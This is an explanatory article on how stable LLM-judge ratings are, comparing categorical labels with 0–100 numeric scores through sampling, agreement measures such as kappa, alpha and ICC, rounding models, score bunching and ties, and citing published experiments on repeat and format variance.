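# Categorical and Numeric Ratings from LLM Judges: Variance, Stability and the Role of Justifications

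## What is an LLM judge, and what makes its ratings stable?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate a text, usually one that another language model wrote. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, label data and supply the scores from which a model learns, largely because they expect judges to cost less than human graders. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as receiving a text, a criterion such as fluency or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, a ranking or a label, and may add an explanation. Some judges serve as stakeholder proxies, prompted to give the rating that a particular affected person or group would give.

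People who build LLM judges often hear that ratings will be steadier and less arbitrary if the judge gives a word such as "good" instead of a number and also writes a reason. Testing that claim requires understanding how a judge produces a rating and what "steadier" could mean.

### From prompt to rating

Imagine a bank that wants to grade its chatbot's replies to customers. It could use this prompt:

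> Read the customer's question and the chatbot's reply. How helpful is the reply? Answer with one word: excellent, good, average or poor.

Or it could change only the last sentence:

> Read the customer's question and the chatbot's reply. How helpful is the reply? Answer with one whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 is best.

The first prompt produces a categorical rating, a choice from a short fixed list of ordered labels. The second produces a numeric rating. The model writes numeric ratings as digits and tends to use only a few of the 101 available values, although researchers often call these ratings continuous.

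Both prompts produce a rating in the same way. A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token, in what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. For one of the bank's replies, the label prompt might put a probability of 0.6 on "good" and 0.4 on "excellent", with almost none on other tokens. Four calls in ten would then return "excellent". The number prompt might spread its probability over 80, 85, 90 and a few other numbers. With either prompt, the bank sees only the answer that was drawn, not how probable the alternatives were.

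Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering $T$ raises the chance of picking the most probable token. At $T=1$ the odds of "good" over "excellent" are 1.5 to 1. At $T=0.5$ they are 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1, and "good" comes up 69% of the time. At $T=0.2$ it comes up 88% of the time. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the bank would get "good" on every call.

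Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that temperature zero hides the model's near-indecision without removing it. It can also skew the result. In a true/false example by Miller, cited in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

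An explanation can affect an LLM judge's rating only if the model writes it before the rating. The model computes the probability of each rating from all the text that precedes it, including its own explanation, so two calls whose explanations begin differently may give the same rating different probabilities.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Identical calls to a hosted model can differ even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation between identical calls to the way servers batch requests from many users. The batch size varies with demand and changes the order of the additions, which shifts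 the token scores very slightly.

Usually the output doesn't change. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can swap them. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With software that fixed the order of the additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but they took longer to generate.

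A judge faces a near-tie when a reply is on the border between "good" and "excellent". In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons between answers, with model versions fixed and temperature set to zero. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, and all four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the range may be due as much to the servers as to the models.

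### Four sources of variation

Repeat variance is the spread of ratings when the same judge gets the same prompt several times, and it is what most people mean when they call a judge unstable. The rating of the same text can also change with the wording of the prompt, the scale, and the choice of judge model.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show why prompt wording needs its own test. Two judges compare answers A and B, and each picks A half the time. One picks at random under every wording. The other always picks A under half the wordings and always picks B under the other half. Repeating a single prompt reveals the first judge's randomness but makes the second look perfectly stable. Variation between repeated calls and variation between wordings can also move in opposite directions. Lowering the temperature of a Qwen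 model from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but raised the paper's measure of dependence on wording almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

A judge's ratings also depend on the numeric scale it is given, even after conversion to a common range. This effect is called scale sensitivity. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen numeric ranges while keeping the answers, criteria and judge fixed. After all ratings were rescaled to 0–100, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the rating the same answer had received on a 0–5 scale. Comparing single ratings also picks up some of the ordinary variance between repeated ratings, so the scale may not account for all of the 14.2%.

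Different judge models often give the same text very different scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, although all twelve correlated with the human marks about equally well (0.47 to 0.56). A rater's constant tendency to score higher or lower than others is called severity. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same documents, and differences between the documents accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores.

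In two studies, the choice of judge explained far more variation than the prompt did on its own, but the prompt's effect also depended on the judge. Messing attributed 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score on 141 safety items to the choice of judge, under 0.5% to prompt wording, and a further 12.4% to wordings that affected judges differently. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), judge identity explained about seven times as much of the variance as prompting strategy did, and the interaction between the two explained more than strategy alone. Averages can also hide the effect of wording on close calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, deliberately paired answers of similar quality and found that a reworded template changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

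In practice, these sources of variation are hard to separate. Scale AI, a company that builds and evaluates AI agents, found that results from the same evaluation varied by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, and attributed this partly to providers changing their models while keeping the same interface. A rating repeated a month later may therefore come from a different model.

### Measuring agreement

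The studies of stability use half a dozen measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ratings. In the invented example below, judge A rates six replies twice, and judge B, a different model, rates them once. The numbers in brackets are the labels coded from 1 to 4.

| Reply | Judge A, first call | Judge A, second call | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | excellent (4) | excellent (4) | good (3) |
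| 2 | excellent (4) | good (3) | good (3) |
| 3 | good (3) | good (3) | average (2) |
| 4 | good (3) | good (3) | average (2) |
| 5 | average (2) | average (2) | poor (1) |
| 6 | average (2) | average (2) | poor (1) |

The coding assumes that the step from poor to average is as large as the step from good to excellent, which may not be true. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that even a mean is not meaningful for ordered categories. Studies of LLM judges compute means anyway, and several of the measures below depend on the coding.

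The standard deviation measures how far repeated ratings typically fall from their mean. For $n$ ratings it is $\sqrt{\sum(x-\bar{x})^2/(n-1)}$. Judge A gave reply 2 a 4 and then a 3, which is a standard deviation of 0.71 levels. The other five replies have a standard deviation of zero, so the average over all six is 0.12. To compare this with a judge that rates from 0 to 100, both sets of ratings must be on the same scale. If poor becomes 0 and excellent becomes 100, one level equals 33 points and 0.71 levels becomes 24 points. Changing a label by even one level therefore moves the rating a long way, which is one reason why rounding to a few labels does not automatically shrink the spread.

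Exact agreement is the share of repeated ratings that are identical. Judge A's two calls give the same rating for five of the six replies, or 83%. The ratings from judge A's first call match judge B's for none of them. When a judge chooses repeatedly between two answers, many studies instead report a flip rate, which Yagubyan defines as the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict.

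Two raters sometimes agree by chance, and this happens more often on scales with fewer options. Raters who choose at random among four equally used labels agree 25% of the time, while with 101 equally used numbers they agree about 1% of the time. Chance agreement also rises when some labels are used more than others. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example with two labels, one of which covers 95% of the items. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

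Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On its first call, judge A rated two of the six replies excellent, two good and two average. On its second, it rated one excellent, three good and two average. Multiplying the two calls' shares for each label and adding the products gives a chance agreement of 0.33. The observed agreement is 0.83, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa between judge A's first call and judge B is −0.29.

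Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. As *K-Alpha Calculator* explains, alpha can also weight mismatches by distance, so that "excellent" against "poor" counts as a worse disagreement than "excellent" against "good". For judge A's two calls, alpha is 0.77 if all mismatches count equally and 0.87 if they are weighted by squared distance. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement.

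Rank correlation compares only the order in which two sets of ratings place the items. Spearman's version ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 0.90 for judge A's two calls. Judge B rated every reply one level lower than judge A did in its first call, so the correlation between those two sets of ratings is 1.00 even though no reply got the same label from both. This difference matters to someone who rejects every reply below "good", but not to someone who only wants to know which reply is best.

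The intraclass correlation, or ICC, does register severity. The version most relevant here, ICC(2,1), rests on a model that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* writes out: each rating is an overall mean plus an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and leftover error. The ICC is the items' share of the total variance:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

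For judge A's first call and judge B, the estimates are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the ICC is 0.62. For judge A's two calls, they are 0.6, 0 and 0.083, so the ICC is 0.88. A second version, the consistency ICC, omits the rater term and would give judge A's first call and judge B a perfect 1.00. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both versions, since a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC indicates a systematic difference between raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the absolute-agreement version to compare judges with people, because rank correlation does not measure differences in the scores themselves.

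The ICC can also mislead, because it depends on how much the rated items differ. If the six replies had been nearly equal in quality, with an item variance of 0.1 instead of 0.6, judge A's ICC would have dropped from 0.88 to 0.55 even though its repeat noise stayed the same.

### Reliability, validity and the advice

When they compare a judge with itself or with other judges, all of these measures concern reliability, which is how consistently a judge rates. Validity is how well the rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues tie reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Systematic error can be large even when random error is zero. A judge that answered "good" to every reply would have no repeat variance and 100% exact agreement, but the bank would learn nothing about the replies from its ratings.

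We can use that distinction to divide the advice to ask for labels and reasons into three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

1. Labels vary less than numbers. A fair test keeps the judge, the texts and the criterion the same, puts both kinds of rating on a common range and allows for chance agreement. It also has to name the source of variation, since labels might steady repeated calls and do nothing about differences between judge models.
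2. Written reasons reduce arbitrary ratings. A rating is arbitrary to the extent that it could have come out differently with no difference in the text or the criterion. The test is whether ratings with a reason move less than ratings without one. A persuasive explanation is not evidence of this, because a model can write one for either of two conflicting ratings.
3. Steadier ratings are better ratings. This is a claim about validity, and only a comparison with something outside the judge, such as known answers or careful human ratings, can support it. It fails if a judge becomes steady by repeating the same mistake, or by giving one label to replies that differ in ways the bank cares about.

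## Why might a few labels vary less than a hundred numbers?

Labels might vary less than numbers because they can hide small changes in a judge's rating. If a judge rates the same response 68 on one run and 73 on another, the numbers differ, but with four labels it would answer "good" both times. However, a change from 73 to 76 can cross the line between "good" and "excellent", which turns a 3-point difference into a difference of a whole label. Whether labels are steadier depends on how often each case occurs, which a simple mathematical model is enough to work out.

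### An impression plus noise

Suppose that on every call the judge arrives at an impression of the reply somewhere between 0 and 100. The impression is the sum of a fixed value $q$, which depends on the reply, and random noise, which changes from call to call and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s = 5$. Given the number prompt, the judge writes the impression as a whole number. Given the label prompt, it writes "poor" below 25, "average" from 25 to 50, "good" from 50 to 75 and "excellent" above that. To put both on a common range, score each label at the midpoint of its band: 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 or 87.5. (The conversion in the previous section, from 0 for poor to 100 for excellent, would make the label spreads below a third larger.)

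A real judge may not contain any such number. The model is useful because the two prompts differ only in rounding, so any difference in the results comes from rounding. One precedent is *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining ratings from several judges. It treats each rating as showing where a hidden quality value falls among ordered thresholds. Each judge has its own thresholds, and a lenient judge has low ones.

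If a reply has $q = 62.5$, in the middle of "good", the noise has to exceed 12.5 points to change the label, which happens on 1.2% of calls. The label score then has a standard deviation of about 2.8, against 5 for the number, so labels are steadier. If a reply has $q = 72$, just below the line for "excellent", about 27% of calls cross the line, and each crossing moves the score by 25 points. The label score then has a standard deviation of $25\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.73}$, or about 11, while the number's is still 5.

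The bank will have replies of both sorts. If the values of $q$ are evenly spread, the model gives these averages (for the standard deviation, the square root of the average variance):

| What the judge writes | Step between ratings | Standard deviation | Exact agreement between two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 1 | 5.0 | 6% |
| Multiples of five | 5 | 5.2 | 27% |
| Four labels | 25 | 8.4 | 77% |

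The table does not account for the ends of the scale. If the scale stops at 0 and 100, "poor" and "excellent" each have only one neighbouring label, and the standard deviations fall to 7.3 for labels and 4.9 for numbers.

So the same judge, with the same noise, looks far steadier with labels when measured by exact agreement, but clearly less steady when measured by standard deviation. The intraclass correlation is also worse with labels, dropping from 0.97 with numbers to 0.93 with labels for replies spread evenly from 0 to 100. Someone who reports only exact agreement will conclude that labels work better, even though the difference mostly reflects the number of options.

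In real ratings, adding points to a scale can reduce exact agreement much more than it increases the spread of scores. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use long-term memories, tried rubrics of five to ten points on 30 samples with three judge models. All three judges gave the same score to 40% of the samples on the five-point rubric and to 13% on the ten-point one, a fall of two thirds. The normalised spread between the judges grew by a fifth, from 0.073 to 0.088. However, 30 samples is very few, and the comparison is between different judges, not repeated calls to one.

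People's ratings show the effect more clearly. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked 87 patients awaiting knee replacement to rate 19 treatment goals twice, at most two weeks apart. Patients repeated their rating exactly 88% of the time on a three-point scale, 75% on a five-point scale and 68% on a nine-point scale. But weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was highest on the nine-point scale, at 0.78, compared with 0.47 on the five-point scale and 0.63 on the three-point scale. Merging the nine-point answers into three groups, with no change to the questionnaire, raised exact agreement from 68% to 91% but lowered weighted kappa from 0.78 to 0.58. Because 88% of the merged answers fell in the top group, two answers would usually have matched by chance.

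### Why rounding alone never helps on average

The result in the table doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If $q$ is evenly spread and the scale has no ends, rounding never lowers the average repeat variance, whatever the noise or label width.

The variance of a rating equals half the average squared difference between ratings from two independent calls on the same reply. For unrounded numbers, that difference is $D$, the difference between the two calls' noise draws. Since $D$ has variance $2s^2$, the repeat variance is $s^2$.

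For labels of width $w$, the two scores differ by $w$ times the number of boundaries between the two impressions. Write $|D|/w$ as $n + f$, where $n$ is a whole number and $f$ the fractional part. Since boundaries come every $w$ points, a gap of this length contains either $n$ or $n+1$ of them, and with evenly spread $q$ it contains $n+1$ with probability $f$. (Two impressions 10 points apart, for example, fall on different sides of a boundary 40% of the time if labels are 25 points wide.) The average squared number of boundaries is therefore

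$$(1-f)\,n^2 + f\,(n+1)^2 = (n+f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

Multiplying by $w^2$ turns the first term back into $D^2$. Halving, and averaging over all values of $D$, gives

$$\text{average repeat variance} = s^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(1-f)\big].$$

Because $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the added term is never negative. With $s = 5$ and $w = 25$, the expectation is 0.1457, so the variance is 25 + 45.5 = 70.5 and the standard deviation is 8.4.

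*Sample variance of rounded variables* (An, 2021) reaches the same result by a different method, writing the average as $s^2 + w^2/12$ minus a term that cannot exceed $w^2/12$. The $w^2/12$ is an old rule of thumb for the variance that rounding adds, which *Non-asymptotic moment bounds for random variables rounded to non-uniformly spaced sets* (2020) traces to Sheppard in 1897. The rule works well when the noise is large compared with the rounding step. With four labels, it overstates the added variance, giving 52 when the exact figure is 45.5.

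Two studies of human questionnaires also give no reason to think that a coarse scale is steadier. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, simulated answers on a continuous scale and grouped the same answers into between 3 and 20 equal bands. On an 11-item test with 200 simulated people, reliability was 0.810 with three bands, 0.848 with seven and 0.856 with no grouping. They then tested 3,434 Taiwanese school students on scales from five points up to a free slider. Not every extra option improved reliability, and the gains flattened at seven or eight options, but the 101-point scale and the slider were still the most reliable.

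### What could make labels steadier

If a judge does turn out to have less repeat variance with labels, something other than rounding must be responsible.

The most likely explanation is a change in the noise itself. The bank's number prompt includes no guidance except that 100 is best. A label prompt could add a description of each level, such as "good: answers the question but leaves out a step the customer needs", which gives the judge something definite to check and might shrink $s$. In the model, the average variance with four labels is about $14.1s$, so $s$ would have to fall from 5 to about 1.8 to match the number prompt's variance of 25. The bank could also add descriptions to the number prompt, defining what scores from 0 to 20 mean, what scores from 20 to 40 mean, and so on. A study that describes the labels but not the numbers therefore tests the descriptions as much as the format.

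Labels also vary less when replies are far from the boundaries between them. With $s = 5$, a label is steadier than a number only if $q$ is at least 8.7 points from the nearest boundary, which leaves only the middle 8 points or so of each 25-point band. Most of a bank chatbot's replies might fall in these middle ranges if it either answers fully or refuses outright, but not if their quality varies gradually from mediocre to good.

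Labels can also vary less than numbers near the ends of the scale. A reply with $q = 95$ is 20 points above the nearest label boundary, so the judge calls it "excellent" almost every time. The label's standard deviation is about 0.1, compared with 4.3 for the number. This case may be common, since judges tend to rate high. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the better response in a pair often scored above 8 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the worse one scored only slightly lower. The judge that Kim and colleagues used gave the top score of 5 in 78.9% of evaluations. With four labels, a judge like that would seem extremely steady, mainly because it would call nearly everything excellent.

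### Favoured numbers

The comparison so far favors the number prompt by assuming that a judge with 101 numbers available uses all of them.

By 2024 there was clear evidence that LLM judges don't use all of a 100-point scale. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 ratings of news summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 100. The ratings clustered at 90 and 95, with smaller peaks at other multiples of five, and scores such as 92 were rare. Most ratings fell between 70 and 100, and the models almost never used 1 to 60, a range that Stureborg and colleagues point out is also largely ignored in school and university grading. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also bunch their scores. The paper also compared scales and found that GPT-4 agreed best with human experts on a scale of 1 to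 10, where the average rank correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.38 on 1 to 100 and 0.34 on 1 to 5.

LLM judges differ in which numbers they favour. In *CBEval* (2024), a study of cognitive biases in language models, grades for 1,000 student essays clustered on multiples of five, and 65 out of 100 was the most common. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that scores concentrated on whole numbers and on the scale's midpoint. The most extreme of these cases was Claude Haiku 4.5 in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). It graded 15 Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps and gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. Across a set of 150 ratings, its mean was 5.03, although it hardly ever gave a score near 5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so it was evidently reading the essays, but it used the scale almost as if the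 only options were pass and fail.

Scores can cluster on a few numbers even when the scale is small. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models score political texts from 1 to 9 for qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Other models' scores clustered at different numbers, and none of the distributions resembled the one the researchers derived from human comparisons of the same texts.

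Models probably favour some numbers over others partly because those numbers appear more often in the training text. In Dolma, a large public training set, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". People often round numbers when they write. But frequency can't explain why one model favours 8 and another favours 6 on the same task, and Stureborg and colleagues call the origin of the bias an open question.

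A high rank correlation can hide the bunching. On the advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B ranked the texts almost equally well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with the human ranking. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in Llama's scores was 0.29, against 0.13 for Qwen's. These scores were already probability-weighted averages of all the numbers each model might have written, but Llama put so much probability on its most likely number that averaging barely spread the scores out. Llama's scores are good enough for ordering the advertisements, but not for measuring how much more negative one is than another.

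A judge that uses only multiples of five is rounding in steps of 5. In the model, this rounding raises exact agreement between repeat ratings from 6% to 27% but barely changes their spread. Some of the consistency that researchers measure in numeric ratings will therefore come from the judge's habit of writing round numbers.

### How many levels is a 0–100 scale worth?

To count how much of the scale a judge really uses, it isn't enough to count distinct values, because a number the judge wrote once would count as much as one it wrote thousands of times. A better measure is the number of effective levels. If $p_i$ is the share of ratings at level $i$, then

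$$\text{effective levels} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Squaring the share of texts that get each rating and adding the squares gives the chance that two randomly chosen texts get the same rating. One divided by that sum is the effective number of levels, which is how many equally used levels would produce as many ties. A judge that gives 80 to half of all texts, 85 to a quarter and 90 to a quarter uses three values but has 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7, effective levels.

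Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured this under unusually controlled conditions in *The Format is the Filter*. Three judge models (from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Nemotron families) rated 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes GPT-4's scores. They rated every response in five formats: accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and two kinds of comparison between responses. For the three formats that rate one response at a time, the prompts differed only in the closing instruction, and the judges always wrote their most probable answer. The 1–5 prompt attached a word to each number, from "very poor" to "excellent", so it is effectively a categorical rating written in digits. The figures below are the reported ranges across the three judges.

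| Format | Values available | Values used | Effective levels | Prompts where the top score is tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 33–37 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale, but the judges' scores had only two to three times as many effective levels. Multiples of five accounted for 99.6% of DeepSeek's scores, 95.9% of Qwen's and 74.7% of Nemotron's. Four numbers (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's scores. Nemotron used multiples of five least often and also agreed least with GPT-4's scores, so a judge that gives an 83 instead of an 85 isn't necessarily more discerning.

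The choice of format explained 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge explained under 0.5%. Gondara and colleagues acknowledge that much of the format's effect is arithmetic, because two random responses must tie at least half the time when there are only two possible answers. Judges can also differ more than these three did. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how one judge may use all five scores on a five-point scale while another uses only three.

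In practice, the bank is choosing between fewer than 4 levels and fewer than 10, rather than between 4 and 101. The study can't settle whether labels are steadier, because each judge rated each response only once in each format. Gondara and colleagues measured how finely judges distinguish between responses. Measuring how often a judge gives the same rating again would require a different experiment.

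### What ties cost

Ties don't matter if the bank only wants to reject replies below "good". But if it drafts four replies and wants to send the best, it has to pick at random when several share the top score. When the judges in the table could only accept or reject, replies tied for the top score on more than three prompts out of four.

The finer formats picked better responses, as measured by GPT-4's scores rather than human judgements. The response rated highest on the 0–100 scale was also GPT-4's top choice for 54–62% of prompts, compared with 48–58% for the 1–5 scale and 48–51% for accept or reject. Choosing at random would have matched GPT-4's top choice for 36% of prompts.

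A judge may give two answers the same score even when it can tell them apart. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 at temperature zero. It used only about 20 different values and gave identical scores to 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied on only 16.1%. Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both answers from 3,662 pairs where its scores had tied and the reference scores had not, and asked which was better. It picked one 98% of the time and agreed with the reference on 78.5% of those pairs. Coarse scoring may not explain all the ties, because seeing two answers side by side gives a judge information that it lacks when it scores them separately. Still, the scores clearly left out some differences that GPT-5 could detect.

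The usual statistics can hide the cost of ties. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation built from pairs: it takes the number of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order, and divides. The version called $\tau_a$ divides by the number of all pairs. The version called $\tau_b$, which many software packages use by default, divides by a smaller number when there are ties. Gondara and colleagues give an example with three responses, where a is better than b and b is better than c. A judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It has ordered two of the three pairs correctly and tied the third, so

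$$\tau_a = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times 3}} \approx 0.82.$$

Yet anyone who uses this judge to find the best response will pick response a only half the time. On the real data, the two versions of $\tau$ ranked the formats in opposite orders. For DeepSeek, accept or reject scored higher than 0–100 on $\tau_b$ (0.55 against 0.52) but much lower on $\tau_a$ (0.22 against 0.38). Someone who compared formats by $\tau_b$ alone would choose the coarsest one and miss its much lower $\tau_a$.

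### Do finer ratings lead to better models?

Developers often use judges to choose training data, so one practical test of a rating format is to train models on the data it selects. Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's ratings to pick the top-scoring response to each prompt, then kept the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those responses. They trained 66 copies of a small Qwen model on these selections and several baselines. Four other judges then compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts against reference answers.

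Selected data generally beat random data, but no format beat another under more than one of the four judges. The formats also produced very different selections. At the 10% level, any two shared about 2% of their combined responses. Perhaps many different selections are good enough for a model of this size to learn what it can.

The format may still make a difference. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons, and worse than those trained on 0–100 selections in 11 of 12. These comparisons overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be. The gaps were also small, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences in win rate of about 3 to 5 percentage points or more.

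*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) studied a setting where ties should do more harm. In its reinforcement learning method, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings tested. The models trained with these ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, only slightly more than the eight expected by chance. Seven of those 10 came from the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and three from the other eight. Finer ratings may help mainly when the judge is good enough to make the finer distinctions correctly.

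## How often does a judge repeat its own rating?

The simple model in the previous section predicts that labels will match exactly more often than numbers but have a larger standard deviation. Testing this on real judges requires having the same judge rate the same replies many times with a label prompt and many times with a number prompt, then reporting both exact agreement and spread. Very few researchers have done anything like this. Most studies of repeated calls test one kind of rating, or use labels for one task and numbers for another, and many report only one of the two measures.

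*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026), which describes a system for assessing research papers, simulates repeated ratings by taking one set of scores for 43 papers and adding noise of an assumed size 2,000 times. It reports intraclass correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 for numeric scores and kappas of 0.61 to 0.71 for categorical ratings. This seems to favour numbers, but the results mostly reflect the assumptions behind the simulation. The paper acknowledges that only real repeated calls could settle the matter.

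### The experiment behind the advice

One source of the advice to use labels is a 2024 experiment by Arize AI, which sells software for evaluating AI systems. Evan Jolley and a colleague misspelled varying shares of the words in a passage and asked GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral-8x7B to score each version from 0 to 10, where a 3 meant that 30% of the words were misspelled. In two further tests, the models scored the share of a text's sentences that expressed sadness or frustration.

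The three models' scores for misspelled passages were inaccurate. GPT-4's median score over several trials was 10 for every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. Claude's scores varied widely between trials, and it sometimes gave scores of 1 to 4 to passages with 80% of their words misspelled. Mixtral, the smallest of the three models, came closest to the right answers.

Only Claude's results show a problem with repeat variance. GPT-4's scores were tightly grouped but wrong, and labels might not have fixed that, because a judge that gives 10 to every passage with more than a tenth of its words misspelled would probably give them all the top label too. The experiment had no label condition, so it couldn't test this. Jolley noticed that GPT-4 behaved almost as if it had only two scores, and suggested that categorical ratings were promising.

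Arize AI later put this more strongly. Its event announcement *How To Navigate Binary vs Score Evals* says the early research clearly showed that "binary evals were the way to go", although the 2024 article tested only scores. Its product documentation page *Evaluation Types* recommends categorical ratings for production systems because scores fluctuate in repeated tests and shift with small changes to the prompt.

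Arize AI's September 2025 retest, *Testing Binary vs Score Evals on the Latest Models* by Aparna Dhinakaran and Sri Chavali, this time included labels. It compared numeric scores with binary labels and letter grades, using newer models such as GPT-5-nano. The scores were somewhat more consistent than in the first test but still bunched into broad bands, and the labels were more stable than the scores.

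This is the most direct support for the advice, but it is a vendor's test. "More stable" could also mean either less spread or more exact agreement, and exact agreement is easier to reach on short scales anyway. The bunching loses detail, but it should not make scores less repeatable.

### Labels and scores on different tasks

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran a larger academic test of repeated calls. They used three open models as judges (Llama-3.1-70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B) and ran each three times at temperature 0.6 on three benchmarks:

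- SummaC has about 5,200 test summaries. The judge writes 0 if a summary is consistent with its source and 1 if it isn't, so this is a categorical rating written in digits.
- SummEval has 1,700 summaries of news articles. The judge rates each from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- MT-Bench consists of conversations with chatbots. For each of 761 pairs, the judge names the better conversation or declares a tie.

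| Judge | SummaC, Krippendorff's alpha | SummaC, minimum exact agreement between two calls | MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 66% | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.628 | 81% | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 89% | 0.563 |

The minimum exact agreement follows from alpha. With two labels, the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$, is at most 0.5. Since alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is at most $(1-\alpha)/2$. For Qwen that is 10.6%, so at least 89% of its repeated labels matched.

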